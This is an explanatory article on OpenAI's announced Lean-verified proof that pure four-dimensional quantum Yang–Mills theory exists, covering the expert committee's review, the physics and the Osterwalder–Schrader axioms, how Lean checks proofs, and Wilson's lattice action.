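# The Lean proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists

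## The announcement, the theory and the proof checker

Quantum Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics that physicists use for the strong and weak nuclear forces. They have relied on it for half a century without a proof that it exists as an exact mathematical object. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had proved this for the pure theory in four dimensions, which has only the force-carrying fields and no matter particles such as quarks. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. A committee of five physicists then examined whether the Lean theorem is really about Yang–Mills theory. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee found the first version slightly too weak and set stronger tests, which the submission passed.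 The result concerns existence only. Yang–Mills theory is the subject of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute posed in 2000. The second half of that problem, called the mass gap, is still open, and nobody has won the prize.

### What OpenAI announced and who checked it

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the physics results together with a proof about the Kakeya conjecture, a problem in harmonic analysis, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain computing problems are. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), OpenAI went on from pure Yang–Mills theory to claim existence proofs for quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the strong force with quarks included) and for a grand unified theory that would complete the Standard Model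 of particle physics.

Those larger claims have a different standing from the pure Yang–Mills proof. When the committee put the rest of OpenAI's material online on 25 November, it marked every item as unassessed. The same day, theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on the social network Mathstodon, quoted a critic who had looked through the material and called the phrase "unified completion of the Standard Model" fraudulent. The critic objected that the construction contains no Higgs field, which gives many particles in the Standard Model their mass. That objection does not apply to the pure theory, which has no Higgs field.

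OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", each of whom would gather a group to make sense of one result and advise on its release. It approached David Gross of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara about the physics. The institute's page for the first statement, *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, treats the existence of Yang–Mills theory as a "subproblem" of the wider claims. The committee took up this part first.

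Gross, who chairs the committee, shared a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory (asymptotic freedom, explained below), though he is not known for rigorous proofs of this kind. According to the physics blog post *Yang-Mills Exists* (4 gravitons, 2026), Arthur Jaffe is a major figure in the effort to make quantum field theories mathematically rigorous, and Michael Douglas has followed progress on this problem for twenty years. The post describes Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov as mathematically strong theorists with no direct connection to the existence problem that the blog's author knew of. Douglas also had recent experience with Lean, since *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) had translated the construction of a much simpler quantum field, one without interactions, into Lean that March. At least two of the five had therefore worked on the mathematics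 of existence before OpenAI contacted them. The blog's author interprets the choice of Gross as chairman as an attempt to win the approval of a pillar of the profession.

According to 4 gravitons, Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had posted work in progress on the same problem, and OpenAI's rough timeline places its own result before that posting.

The main dates, all in 2026:

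- **26 October.** OpenAI announces the result.
- **3 November.** In a second statement, Douglas and colleagues report that they are comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the work is going well.
- **9 November.** The committee announces that it will put the proof on the code-sharing site GitHub, as reported by Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*.
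- **10 November.** The proof appears there with a part still missing. The committee publishes a favourable assessment that also lists unresolved questions, according to Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, a Russian explainer.
- **25 November.** After protests over the withheld material, the committee releases everything else it holds.

### Gauge fields, and why gluons feel one another

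A field is a quantity with a value at every point of space and time, like temperature in a room. DoNews explains gauge fields with clocks. If every clock is put forward by an hour, the time differences between cities stay the same. But if people in each city set their clocks independently, a traveller who flies from Beijing to Japan finds that her watch no longer matches the local time, and she needs to know the offset between the two places. A gauge field is, roughly, the table of such offsets between neighbouring points. The setting of each clock is a convention, but the offsets have physical meaning, because a traveller who goes round a closed loop and adds them up may come home with a clock that disagrees with the one that stayed behind, and resetting clocks along the way cannot remove the difference.

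In electromagnetism each clock has a single hand and each offset is an angle. Turning the hand by 30 degrees and then by 50 gives the same result as 50 and then 30. A *group* is a collection of operations that one can chain together and undo, and it is *abelian* if their order never matters. In 1954 Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a theory that allows *non-abelian* groups, in which the order can matter. Rotations of a solid object are an everyday example. A book tipped forward and then given a quarter turn on the table ends up facing differently than if the quarter turn had come first. For the strong force the group is SU(3), the 3×3 complex matrices that preserve lengths and have determinant 1.

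One extra term in the equations carries the whole difference. Write $A_\mu$ for the gauge field, where $\mu$ runs over the four directions of spacetime and each $A_\mu(x)$ is a small matrix. The strength of the field, which measures the disagreement around a tiny loop, is

$$F_{\mu\nu} = \partial_\mu A_\nu - \partial_\nu A_\mu + [A_\mu, A_\nu], \qquad [A_\mu, A_\nu] = A_\mu A_\nu - A_\nu A_\mu .$$

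The last term vanishes when the order of multiplication makes no difference, as in electromagnetism. The theory then assigns to every possible field one number, the action:

$$S(A) = \frac{1}{4g^2}\int |F(x)|^2 \, d^4x ,$$

where $|F|^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the components and $g$, the coupling constant, sets the strength of the force. In the abelian case $F$ is linear in $A$, so the action contains only products of two $A$'s, and a theory of that sort describes waves that pass through one another undisturbed. Two beams of light do just this (nearly so: Antipov notes that light does very rarely scatter off light, through quantum effects involving other particles). In the non-abelian case the square of $F$ also contains products of three and four $A$'s. Those products describe encounters in which three or four of the field's own particles meet at a point. The particles of the strong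 force are gluons, and physicists express the same fact by saying that gluons carry the "colour charge" to which the strong force responds, whereas light carries no electric charge.

Pure Yang–Mills theory has no matter in it, but its fields still interact. In quantum chromodynamics without quarks, for example, the gluons still act on each other. This interaction makes the existence problem hard, since a theory of waves that don't interact has had a rigorous construction for decades.

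### The path integral and the cutoff

In classical physics a field follows one definite history, which the equations of motion pick out. In quantum physics every conceivable history contributes, and a prediction is a weighted average over all of them. Richard Feynman's name for this average was the path integral. Mathematicians prefer to treat time as a fourth direction of space, because the weights then become ordinary positive numbers, and the average of some measurable quantity $O$ is

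$$\langle O \rangle = \frac{1}{Z}\int O(A)\, e^{-S(A)}\, \mathcal{D}A, \qquad Z = \int e^{-S(A)}\, \mathcal{D}A .$$

Fields with a large action count for little. The number $Z$ makes the weights add up to one.

As written, the formula has no meaning. The symbol $\mathcal{D}A$ means integrating over the value of the field at every point of spacetime, and there are infinitely many points. An integral needs a notion of volume, and the usual one does not extend to infinitely many dimensions. Halving a unit box along each of $n$ directions produces $2^n$ smaller boxes, each with a fraction $1/2^n$ of the volume. As $n$ grows without bound, this fraction tends to zero, so if the unit box keeps a finite volume, every half-size box must have volume zero. Changing the units does not fix this. The factor $e^{-S(A)}$ does not make the integral well defined either, because the fields that dominate the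 average are so jagged that $|F(x)|^2$ has no finite value at a point, and the action of a typical field is infinite.

Physicists avoid this problem with a *cutoff*, a rule for ignoring detail below some small distance. The best-known cutoff is a lattice, which replaces spacetime with a grid of points with spacing $a$ inside a finite box and attaches one element of the group to each link between neighbouring points. A grid with ten points along each of the four directions has 10,000 points and, if opposite faces of the box join up, 40,000 links. An element of SU(3) takes eight real numbers to specify, so the path integral becomes an ordinary integral over 320,000 variables. This integral exists because the group has finite volume and the weight is a smooth function.

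But the answer depends on the grid, and nature as far as anyone knows has no grid. To obtain the theory itself one has to let $a$ shrink to zero while the box grows to fill all of space, and show that the averages settle down to definite values. This is the *continuum limit*. Changing the spacing while holding $g$ fixed does not work, because the coupling constant in the action describes the force at the scale of the grid, and that strength varies with distance. So $g$ has to change along with $a$. For the group SU($N$), the standard calculation gives, when $a$ is small,

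$$g(a)^2 \approx \frac{24\pi^2}{11\,N\,\log\!\big(1/(a\Lambda)\big)} ,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a fixed inverse length that sets the scale of the theory. The coupling goes to zero as the grid gets finer. This is asymptotic freedom, the discovery for which Gross shared the Nobel Prize: seen from very close, gluons hardly affect one another.

Existence, in the sense of OpenAI's announcement, means that an exact theory remains once the cutoff is removed. The theory must also meet further conditions, such as the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms, which guarantee that one can turn the fourth direction of space back into time. As the cutoff is removed, the averages might fail to converge, or they might converge to a theory in which the particles no longer interact. The second outcome is a real danger for other theories. Art of Problem Solving's *Yang-Mills Theory* points out that in most interacting theories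 known in four dimensions the force grows at short distances, apparently without limit, so a version valid at all scales would seem to have no interactions left. Pure Yang–Mills theory with a non-abelian group escapes that argument because its coupling weakens at short distances.

### Why physicists trusted the theory anyway

Asymptotic freedom was one reason for confidence, because approximate methods can follow a limit in which the coupling goes to zero, and those methods showed no sign of trouble. Experiment was another reason. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description of the prize problem by Jaffe and Edward Witten, recounts how asymptotic freedom and other discoveries of the 1960s and 70s made it possible to describe the nuclear force by a theory with group SU(3). Physicists have tested that theory at accelerators ever since.

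Then there are the computer simulations. Most of a proton's mass comes from the motion and interaction of the quarks and gluons inside it, where the usual approximation (treating the interaction as a small correction) is no use. Lattice calculations have nevertheless produced a quantitative account of that mass from first principles, a success that the physicist Nathaniel Craig cites in Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026). (Craig's own proposal there, which he worked out with OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra, is a separate piece of work from the October announcement.)

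This is strong evidence that the limit exists, since it is hard to imagine a theory with no continuum limit describing the proton correctly. But it can never become a proof, because a simulation runs at a few spacings and extrapolates to zero, while a proof has to establish the limit itself. By the formula above, halving $g^2$ takes $a\Lambda$ from $1/10$ to $1/100$, and halving it again takes it to $1/10{,}000$. Each tenfold refinement multiplies the number of points in a four-dimensional box by 10,000, so computers will not get much closer to zero spacing.

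The missing definition did not matter for most purposes. According to the blog 4 gravitons, physicists had well-tested approximations for everything they wanted to calculate, and would need the definition only in some contested corner case where a sceptic demanded certainty. Few people worked on the problem, because few knew both the mathematics and the physics it required, and it looked too hard and not urgent enough to build a career on. The blog's author had also expected trouble getting a quarrelsome field to agree that any given approach solved the problem. That worry explains much of why OpenAI wanted a committee.

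### The mass gap

Yang and Mills knew their theory had a flaw but published it anyway, partly because they found it very beautiful. According to DoNews, Yang recalled in a 2019 conversation that the theory seemed to require charged particles with no mass, which nobody had ever seen. Wolfgang Pauli had reached similar equations earlier, but this problem kept him from publishing them.

On paper, the equations still show only massless quarks and gluons, as nLab, an online reference work for mathematics and physics, observes. But physicists expect that interactions bind the gluons to one another, and that every particle the pure theory allows in isolation has a mass. If the vacuum has energy zero, there should be a number $\Delta > 0$, called the mass gap, such that no state has an energy strictly between 0 and $\Delta$. The mass gap is closely related to confinement, the fact that no one has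 ever detected a free quark.

A theory must be defined before anyone can ask about its lowest energy, so existence has to be proved before the mass gap. Proving existence does not also prove the gap, because asymptotic freedom gives control over the theory only at short distances, where the force is weak. The gap depends on long distances, where the force is strong and the approximations fail. OpenAI's proof establishes existence but does not address the gap.

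### Lean from the beginning

A mathematical proof on paper is an argument addressed to other mathematicians, who fill in the small steps themselves. A proof in Lean has no small steps left to fill in. Its author writes three kinds of thing. A *definition* fixes what a word means. A *statement* asserts something in terms of those words. A *proof* is a piece of code that leads from what is already established to the statement. Here is a complete theorem in two lines:

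```lean
theorem sum_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line names the theorem `sum_swap` and introduces two natural numbers, `a` and `b`. The statement, that the order of addition makes no difference, is between the colon and `:=`. The second line is the proof, which just cites a fact already in Lean's library.

When someone runs this file, Lean turns the proof into a long, fully explicit object and passes it to the *kernel*, a small program that checks every step against a fixed list of logical rules. The check is the same no matter who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. The parts of Lean that help people (or AI models) find proofs are large and may contain bugs, but nothing they produce counts as proved until the kernel accepts it.

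This is why mathematicians trust such a check so much. In September 2026, OpenAI had used Lean for its proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, which solved another Millennium Prize problem. Scientific American wrote then that the proof's certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness", and Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

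What the computer does not check is whether the statement means what its author says it means. Change the name `sum_swap` to `yang_mills_exists` and the file compiles exactly as before. Nobody would fall for that, but definitions can go wrong in the same way and are much harder to catch:

```lean
def plus (a b : Nat) : Nat := 0
theorem plus_swap (a b : Nat) : plus a b = plus b a := rfl
```

Lean accepts this too. (The word `rfl` means that the two sides are equal by definition.) The theorem is correct, but it has nothing to do with addition, because `plus` returns zero whatever the numbers are. A reader who looked only at the second line would not know this. In a project on quantum field theory, the definitions build on one another in many layers, and a slightly loose condition in one of them can let through an object that no physicist would recognise. The committee therefore concentrated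 on the definitions and the statement, and relied on Lean to check the steps of the proof.

*Mathlib*, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean, reduces the danger. It covers numbers, groups, integrals and much more, and people review each addition before it goes in. Many people have read and used its definitions, so someone would probably have noticed an error in one of them. A definition that an AI model wrote last month for one purpose has not been checked in this way.

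In Lean, an author who has not yet proved a statement can type `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean issues a warning and continues as if the proof were there. A file can therefore compile with a gap in it, so a finished proof must contain no `sorry`, either in its own text or in anything it relies on.

The second word is *axiom*, which the two professions use differently. In Lean an axiom is a statement that the author declares true without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms about logic and sets, which hardly anybody disputes. Any further axiom is an assumption, and if it is false or as strong as the conclusion, the theorem is worthless. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, and an overlooked `sorry` appears in that list too. Neither check tests the definitions. *New Member* (Washburn, 2025), a July 2025 post on the Lean community's forum by a self-described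 outsider to academia, advertised a 9,250-line Yang–Mills proof, built on the author's own framework, as free of both axioms and `sorry`. The proof has no connection with OpenAI. Its final theorem is that a certain object satisfies a condition named `is_pure_su3_ym`, so its significance depends on how that condition is defined.

Physicists use the word "axiom" in a different sense from Lean. The Osterwalder–Schrader axioms are properties that a candidate theory must have to count as a quantum field theory, and whoever constructs the theory has to prove each of them. In a sound Lean proof, they are part of the theorem's conclusion. If one of them appeared in Lean's own list of axioms, the author would have assumed what needed to be proved.

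## What a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists has to show

The reference point for any claim to have proved that Yang–Mills theory exists is *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, which Jaffe and Witten wrote for the Clay Institute. The problem is to prove that, for every compact simple group, a non-trivial quantum Yang–Mills theory exists on $\mathbb{R}^4$ and has a mass gap. To count as existing, the theory must have properties at least as strong as the axioms published by Arthur Wightman and Lars Gårding and those published by Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader.

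### The official problem

A compact group has finite volume. A simple group is non-abelian and does not split into smaller independent groups. The groups SU($N$) with $N \geq 2$ are both compact and simple, as are most rotation groups and a few exceptional cases, but the group of electromagnetism is not simple. The problem requires a proof for every compact simple group, so a proof for only SU(3), the group of the strong force, would not be enough.

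Wightman's axioms describe a quantum field theory in ordinary spacetime. They require a space of quantum states (a Hilbert space) on which the symmetries of special relativity act, energy that is never negative, and a single vacuum. Measurements at two places that no light signal can connect must not disturb each other. None of these axioms involves a gauge group, so Jaffe and Witten need further conditions to specify which theory they mean.

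The first concerns operators, the quantum versions of measurable quantities. A change of gauge convention (resetting the clocks, in the earlier analogy) alters the matrices $F_{ij}(x)$ but not the traces of their products, such as $\operatorname{tr} F_{ij}F_{kl}(x)$. Jaffe and Witten ask for local operators that correspond to all the gauge-invariant polynomials in $F$ and its covariant derivatives. They say in a footnote that no natural one-to-one correspondence exists. A product of quantum fields at a single point is infinite, so physicists make it finite by subtracting simpler operators, and they have some freedom in how much of each to subtract. The whole space of polynomials up to a given dimension should therefore match the whole space of operators up to that dimension.

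The other condition concerns short distances. There the correlations between these operators should agree with the predictions of asymptotic freedom and textbook perturbation theory (the method that treats the interaction as a small correction). Take $\operatorname{tr}F^2$, the sum of the terms $\operatorname{tr}F_{\mu\nu}F_{\mu\nu}$, at two points a distance $r$ apart. $F$ has the units of one over length squared, so the correlation has to scale roughly as $r^{-8}$. To leading order two gluons travel between the points, and each contributes a factor $g^2$, where $g$ is the coupling at distance $r$. Since $g^2$ falls like $1/\log(1/(r\Lambda))$, the prediction is

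$$\langle \operatorname{tr}F^2(x)\,\operatorname{tr}F^2(y)\rangle \;\approx\; \frac{C}{r^8\,\log^2\!\big(1/(r\Lambda)\big)} \qquad (r \to 0)$$

for some constant $C$. If the gluons did not interact, the power of $r$ would be the same but there would be no logarithm. The required predictions also include a stress tensor, which is a local operator for the density of energy and momentum, and an operator product expansion. The latter is a rule for replacing two operators at nearby points by a sum of single operators, with coefficients that blow up in a prescribed way as the points meet.

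These requirements all belong to the existence half of the problem. The mass gap half adds the gap $\Delta$ above the vacuum. Jaffe and Witten call the largest possible value of $\Delta$ the mass $m$ and require it to be finite, which rules out an empty theory, where the vacuum is the only state and the gap would be infinite.

Although a theory must exist before it can have a mass gap, Jaffe and Witten expected the proofs of existence and of the gap to be linked in practice. They thought that known methods could probably be extended to construct the theory on a four-dimensional torus (a finite box whose opposite faces join up), but they saw no way to get from there to $\mathbb{R}^4$. They presumed that a lower bound on the gap that held for boxes of every size would make that step possible. So anyone who proves existence on $\mathbb{R}^4$ without proving a mass gap needs another way to get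 from the box to $\mathbb{R}^4$.

Jaffe and Witten also exclude, again in a footnote, proofs of the existence part by *compactness*, unless other techniques establish the properties of the limit, such as the axioms and the mass gap. Many existence proofs in analysis use compactness: if a sequence of approximations stays within bounds, some subsequence of it converges. Such an argument produces a limit but does not identify it. For example, the numbers $1, -1, 1, -1, \dots$ stay within bounds, and one subsequence converges to 1 while another converges to $-1$.

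### The Osterwalder–Schrader axioms

Wightman's conditions are hard to verify for a theory defined by a path integral, because the path integral makes sense only after time has become a fourth direction of space. Osterwalder and Schrader found conditions that one can check in the Euclidean setting and that guarantee a way back. Their axioms concern the Schwinger functions, which are the averages of products of the field at distinct points:

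$$S_n(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \langle \varphi(x_1)\cdots\varphi(x_n)\rangle .$$

Here $\varphi$ is a single real field. In Yang–Mills theory, gauge-invariant operators such as $\operatorname{tr}F^2$ would replace it. $S_n(f)$ denotes the integral of $S_n$ against a smooth, rapidly decaying test function $f$, and $\theta$ denotes the reflection that sends time $t$ to $-t$.

1. *Regularity.* For some fixed $C$, $\gamma$ and $s$,
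$$|S_n(f)| \le C\,(n!)^{\gamma}\,\|f\|_{ns},$$
where $\|f\|_k$ measures the size of $f$ and its first $k$ derivatives. The Schwinger functions may blow up when points meet, and they may grow with $n$, but only at a limited rate. Otherwise the continuation to real time can fail.

2. *Euclidean invariance.* For every rotation $R$ and shift $b$,
$$S_n(Rx_1+b,\dots,Rx_n+b) = S_n(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$
This turns into the symmetry of special relativity once time is time again.

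3. *Reflection positivity.* For every finite list of test functions $f_0, f_1, \dots$ that vanish unless all their times are positive and in increasing order,
$$\sum_{n,m} S_{n+m}\big(\overline{\theta f_n}\otimes f_m\big) \ge 0 .$$
The sum is the squared length of a quantum state. If it could be negative, so could probabilities.

4. *Symmetry.* For every permutation $\pi$,
$$S_n(x_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_{\pi(n)}) = S_n(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$
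In real time this gives the independence of measurements that no light signal can connect.

5. *Clustering.* For every nonzero shift $b$ in a spatial direction, as $\lambda\to\infty$,
$$S_{n+m}(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1+\lambda b,\dots,y_m+\lambda b) \to S_n(x_1,\dots,x_n)\,S_m(y_1,\dots,y_m).$$
Distant groups of points become statistically independent, which makes the vacuum unique.

The growth condition in the first axiom was a later correction. As Douglas and colleagues recount in their work on the free field, Osterwalder and Schrader's 1973 list lacked the condition, but the reconstruction theorem in their second paper (1975) needs it. Anyone formalizing "the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms" therefore has to choose a version.

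Reflection positivity is the axiom with the most physics in it. Take any expression $A$ built from the field at positive times, and declare the average of $\overline{\theta A}\,A$ to be its squared length. That gives a space of states. Moving $A$ later by a time $t$ then acts on the states as $e^{-tH}$, and this defines the energy operator $H$. When the energies are discrete, an operator $O$ with average zero has the correlation

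$$\langle O(t)\,O(0)\rangle = \sum_n |c_n|^2\, e^{-E_n t},$$

where $E_n$ are the energies of the states that $O$ can create from the vacuum, and $|c_n|^2$ measures how readily it creates each one. A Euclidean correlation must therefore be a mixture of decaying exponentials with positive weights. The slowest decay rate is the lowest energy that $O$ can excite, so a mass gap appears in the Euclidean theory as exponential decay.

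Many valid random processes fail this test. For example, $G(t)=e^{-t^2}$ is a valid correlation function for a random signal. Reflecting one time turns differences into sums, so for the times $\tfrac12$ and $1$, reflection positivity requires $G(1)\,G(2) \ge G(\tfrac32)^2$. The left side is $e^{-5}\approx 0.0067$ and the right side is $e^{-4.5}\approx 0.0111$, so the signal cannot come from a quantum theory. For $G(t)=e^{-t}$ the two sides are equal, so the inequality holds.

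### The version with a probability measure

James Glimm and Jaffe later restated the conditions in terms of a single object, a probability measure $\mu$ on the space of all possible fields. The fields are so rough that they have values only when averaged against a test function, which gives a random number $\varphi(f)$. Everything about $\mu$ is contained in the generating functional

$$S(f) = \int e^{i\varphi(f)}\,d\mu(\varphi).$$

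Douglas and colleagues list the axioms under the labels OS0 to OS4:

- OS0, analyticity: $S(z_1f_1+\dots+z_Nf_N)$ is an analytic function of the complex numbers $z_1,\dots,z_N$, everywhere. All averages of products then exist, as derivatives of $S$.
- OS1, regularity: $|S(f)| \le \exp\big[c\,(\|f\|_{L^1}+\|f\|_{L^p}^p)\big]$ for some $c>0$ and some $p$ between 1 and 2. If $p=2$, the two-point function must also be locally integrable.
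- OS2, invariance: $S(f)=S(Ef)$ for every translation, rotation and reflection $E$.
- OS3, reflection positivity: $\int \overline{\theta A}\,A\,d\mu \ge 0$ for every finite sum $A$ of exponentials of the field at positive times.
- OS4, ergodicity: the average of a quantity over a long stretch of time tends to its average over $\mu$. This does the work of clustering.

Symmetry is no longer on the list because it holds automatically. Inside the integral, $\varphi(x)\varphi(y)$ is a product of ordinary numbers, so their order doesn't matter.

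The measure version is stronger than the original, so fewer theories satisfy it. In his blog post *Formalization of QFT?* (2026), Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, calls it a straitjacket that fits only real scalar fields. In a comment on the post, Erhard Seiler, who wrote a standard 1982 monograph on such gauge theories, agrees that physics does not motivate a positive measure the way it motivates reflection positivity. Requiring a positive measure excludes, for example, theories with a topological term, because their weights are complex. Pure Yang–Mills theory without such a term has positive weights, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

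The Glimm–Jaffe list cannot be carried over word for word to the operators that Jaffe and Witten ask for, because OS1 fails when $\operatorname{tr}F^2$ replaces $\varphi$. In four dimensions a function that blows up as $r^{-k}$ is locally integrable only for $k<4$, and the correlation of $\operatorname{tr}F^2$ blows up almost as fast as $r^{-8}$. The original axioms avoid this problem because they involve only distinct points. A formal statement about Yang–Mills theory therefore has to adapt the Glimm–Jaffe list or go back to Schwinger functions.

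Seiler also criticizes the official problem because neither Wightman's axioms nor Osterwalder and Schrader's fully suit a gauge theory. They may suit gauge-invariant fields such as the energy-momentum tensor, but it isn't clear that such fields capture everything physical in a theory like quantum chromodynamics. Wightman, with Franco Strocchi, favoured a different framework for gauge theories, in which some vectors have negative squared length. Seiler's criticism is fair if the axioms are meant as a complete description, but it matters less when they are used as a test of existence, because Jaffe and Witten ask only about gauge-invariant operators.

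### A theory that passes easily

The free scalar field has no interactions at all. Its measure $\mu$ is Gaussian, an infinite-dimensional bell curve, and everything follows from the two-point function

$$K(x-y) = \int \frac{d^4p}{(2\pi)^4}\,\frac{e^{ip\cdot(x-y)}}{p^2+m^2}, \qquad S(f) = e^{-\frac12 (f,Kf)},$$

where $(f,Kf)$ stands for $\iint f(x)K(x-y)f(y)\,d^4x\,d^4y$ and $m>0$ is the mass.

Most of the axioms can be checked in a line each. $K$ depends only on the distance between $x$ and $y$, so the theory is invariant. $S$ is the exponential of a quadratic expression, so it is analytic. The regularity bound holds with $p=2$ and $c=1/(2m^2)$ because $1/(p^2+m^2)$ never exceeds $1/m^2$. At short distances $K$ behaves like $1/(4\pi^2r^2)$, which is integrable. At long distances it decays like $e^{-mr}$ (up to a power of $r$), so clustering holds. As Woit points out, reflection positivity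 is the only axiom that isn't obvious.

To prove it, do the integral over the time component $p_0$ first. With $\omega=\sqrt{\mathbf{k}^2+m^2}$, where $\mathbf{k}$ is the spatial part of $p$,

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{dp_0}{2\pi}\,\frac{e^{ip_0t}}{p_0^2+\omega^2} = \frac{e^{-\omega|t|}}{2\omega}.$$

The integrand has poles at $p_0=\pm i\omega$. For $t>0$, we close the contour around the upper pole, whose residue gives the right-hand side. The same argument with the lower pole handles $t<0$.

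Now take a test function $f$ that vanishes at negative times, and let $\hat f(t,\mathbf{k})$ be its Fourier transform in the three space directions. Reflection positivity for the two-point function is the claim that $(\theta f,Kf)\ge0$, with a complex conjugate on the first $f$. The reflected function lives at times $-s$ and the other at times $t$, with $s$ and $t$ both positive. The time difference is $t-(-s)=s+t$, so the absolute value drops out:

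$$(\theta f,Kf)=\int\!\frac{d^3k}{(2\pi)^3}\,\frac{1}{2\omega}\int_0^\infty\!\!\int_0^\infty \overline{\hat f(s,\mathbf{k})}\,\hat f(t,\mathbf{k})\,e^{-\omega(s+t)}\,ds\,dt .$$

And $e^{-\omega(s+t)}=e^{-\omega s}e^{-\omega t}$. The double integral splits into a number times its own complex conjugate:

$$(\theta f,Kf)=\int\!\frac{d^3k}{(2\pi)^3}\,\frac{1}{2\omega}\,\left|\int_0^\infty e^{-\omega t}\hat f(t,\mathbf{k})\,dt\right|^2 \ge 0 .$$

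The integrals over position and momentum in this calculation do not converge absolutely as first written, so one cannot simply swap their order. Douglas and colleagues therefore write $1/(p^2+m^2)$ as $\int_0^\infty e^{-s(p^2+m^2)}ds$, after which all the integrals converge.

It remains to go from the two-point function to the whole measure. For real test functions $f_1,\dots,f_N$ at positive times, OS3 says that the matrix with entries $S(f_i-\theta f_j)$ is positive semidefinite, meaning that it never gives a negative value in a quadratic form. Expanding the exponent gives

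$$S(f_i-\theta f_j)=e^{-\frac12(f_i,Kf_i)}\;e^{-\frac12(f_j,Kf_j)}\;e^{(\theta f_i,Kf_j)} .$$

As just shown, the matrix with entries $(\theta f_i,Kf_j)$ is positive semidefinite. Issai Schur proved that the entrywise product of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite. The entrywise powers of our matrix are therefore positive semidefinite, and so is the exponential series built from them. The two remaining factors only rescale rows and columns.

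The factor $e^{-\omega t}$ also gives the energies. A particle with momentum $\mathbf{k}$ has energy $\omega=\sqrt{\mathbf{k}^2+m^2}\ge m$, and states with several particles have more. No energies lie between 0 and $m$, so the mass gap is exactly $m$.

This theory on $\mathbb{R}^4$ satisfies every axiom and has a mass gap, and the proof takes about a page. *Osterwalder-Schrader Axioms for the Gaussian Free Field* (2026) proves in Lean that it satisfies the axioms in every dimension from two upwards. The statement "there is a theory that satisfies the axioms" is therefore true for reasons unrelated to Yang–Mills theory, so the important words in the official statement are "non-trivial" and "Yang–Mills".

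### How to tell that a theory interacts

For a scalar field there is a simple test. In a Gaussian theory the four-point function is a sum over the three ways to pair up the points:

$$S_4(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)=K_{12}K_{34}+K_{13}K_{24}+K_{14}K_{23},$$

with $K_{ij}$ short for $K(x_i-x_j)$. If the true four-point function differs from this, the field isn't Gaussian, and mathematicians usually take that as proof of an interaction. The test has teeth. The simplest interacting scalar theory, with a $\varphi^4$ term in its action, exists in two and three dimensions. In four, according to Douglas and colleagues, Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved in 2021 that it becomes Gaussian when the cutoff goes. (The mathematician Arnold Neumaier, commenting on Woit's post, objects that this proof covers only theories that come from a lattice in the usual way.)

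The same test can mislead in a gauge theory, because the permitted operators are themselves products of fields. If $X$ is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1, then $X^2-1$ also has mean 0, but the average of its cube is 8, whereas a Gaussian variable with mean 0 would give 0. Similarly, $\operatorname{tr}F^2$ has non-Gaussian correlations even in a theory of free gluons, which for SU(3) amounts to eight independent copies of electromagnetism without charges. That free theory satisfies the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms, so a proof that $\operatorname{tr}F^2$ is not Gaussian would not rule it out. A convincing condition has to test whether the gluons interact with one another.

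### The lattice theory

The most concrete way to connect a limit with Yang–Mills theory is to start from a cutoff version that everybody recognises. Kenneth Wilson introduced this version in 1974. It uses the lattice with spacing $a$ described earlier, and the element $U$ of SU($N$) on each link plays the role of the clock offset between the link's two ends. A link in direction $\mu$ carries $U\approx e^{aA_\mu}$, where $A_\mu$ is the continuum field, and crossing the link backwards gives $U^{-1}$.

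The smallest closed path on the grid is a square, or *plaquette*. Going round it multiplies four link variables:

$$U_p = U_1\,U_2\,U_3^{-1}\,U_4^{-1} .$$

If there is no disagreement around the square, $U_p$ is the identity matrix. Changing the convention at every grid point, by group elements $h(x)$, replaces each link from $x$ to $y$ by $h(x)\,U\,h(y)^{-1}$. The factors in the middle cancel, $U_p$ becomes $h(x)\,U_p\,h(x)^{-1}$, and its trace stays the same. Wilson's action adds up the disagreement of all the plaquettes:

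$$S_W = \beta\sum_p\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\operatorname{Re}\operatorname{tr}U_p\Big),\qquad \beta=\frac{2N}{g^2}.$$

For small $a$ it reduces to the action of Yang and Mills. Multiplying out the four exponentials gives $U_p\approx e^{a^2F_{\mu\nu}}$, and the commutator in $F$ appears because the order of multiplication matters. The linear term has no trace, so the first contribution is quadratic:

$$1-\frac1N\operatorname{Re}\operatorname{tr}U_p \approx \frac{a^4}{2N}\operatorname{tr}\big(F_{\mu\nu}^\dagger F_{\mu\nu}\big)$$

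(no sum over $\mu$ and $\nu$). Multiplying by $\beta=2N/g^2$ leaves $a^4/g^2$ times the trace, and summing $a^4$ over the grid is the same as integrating over space. With the usual normalisation of the components of $F$, the result is $\frac{1}{4g^2}\int|F|^2d^4x$, which is why $\beta$ includes the factor $2N$.

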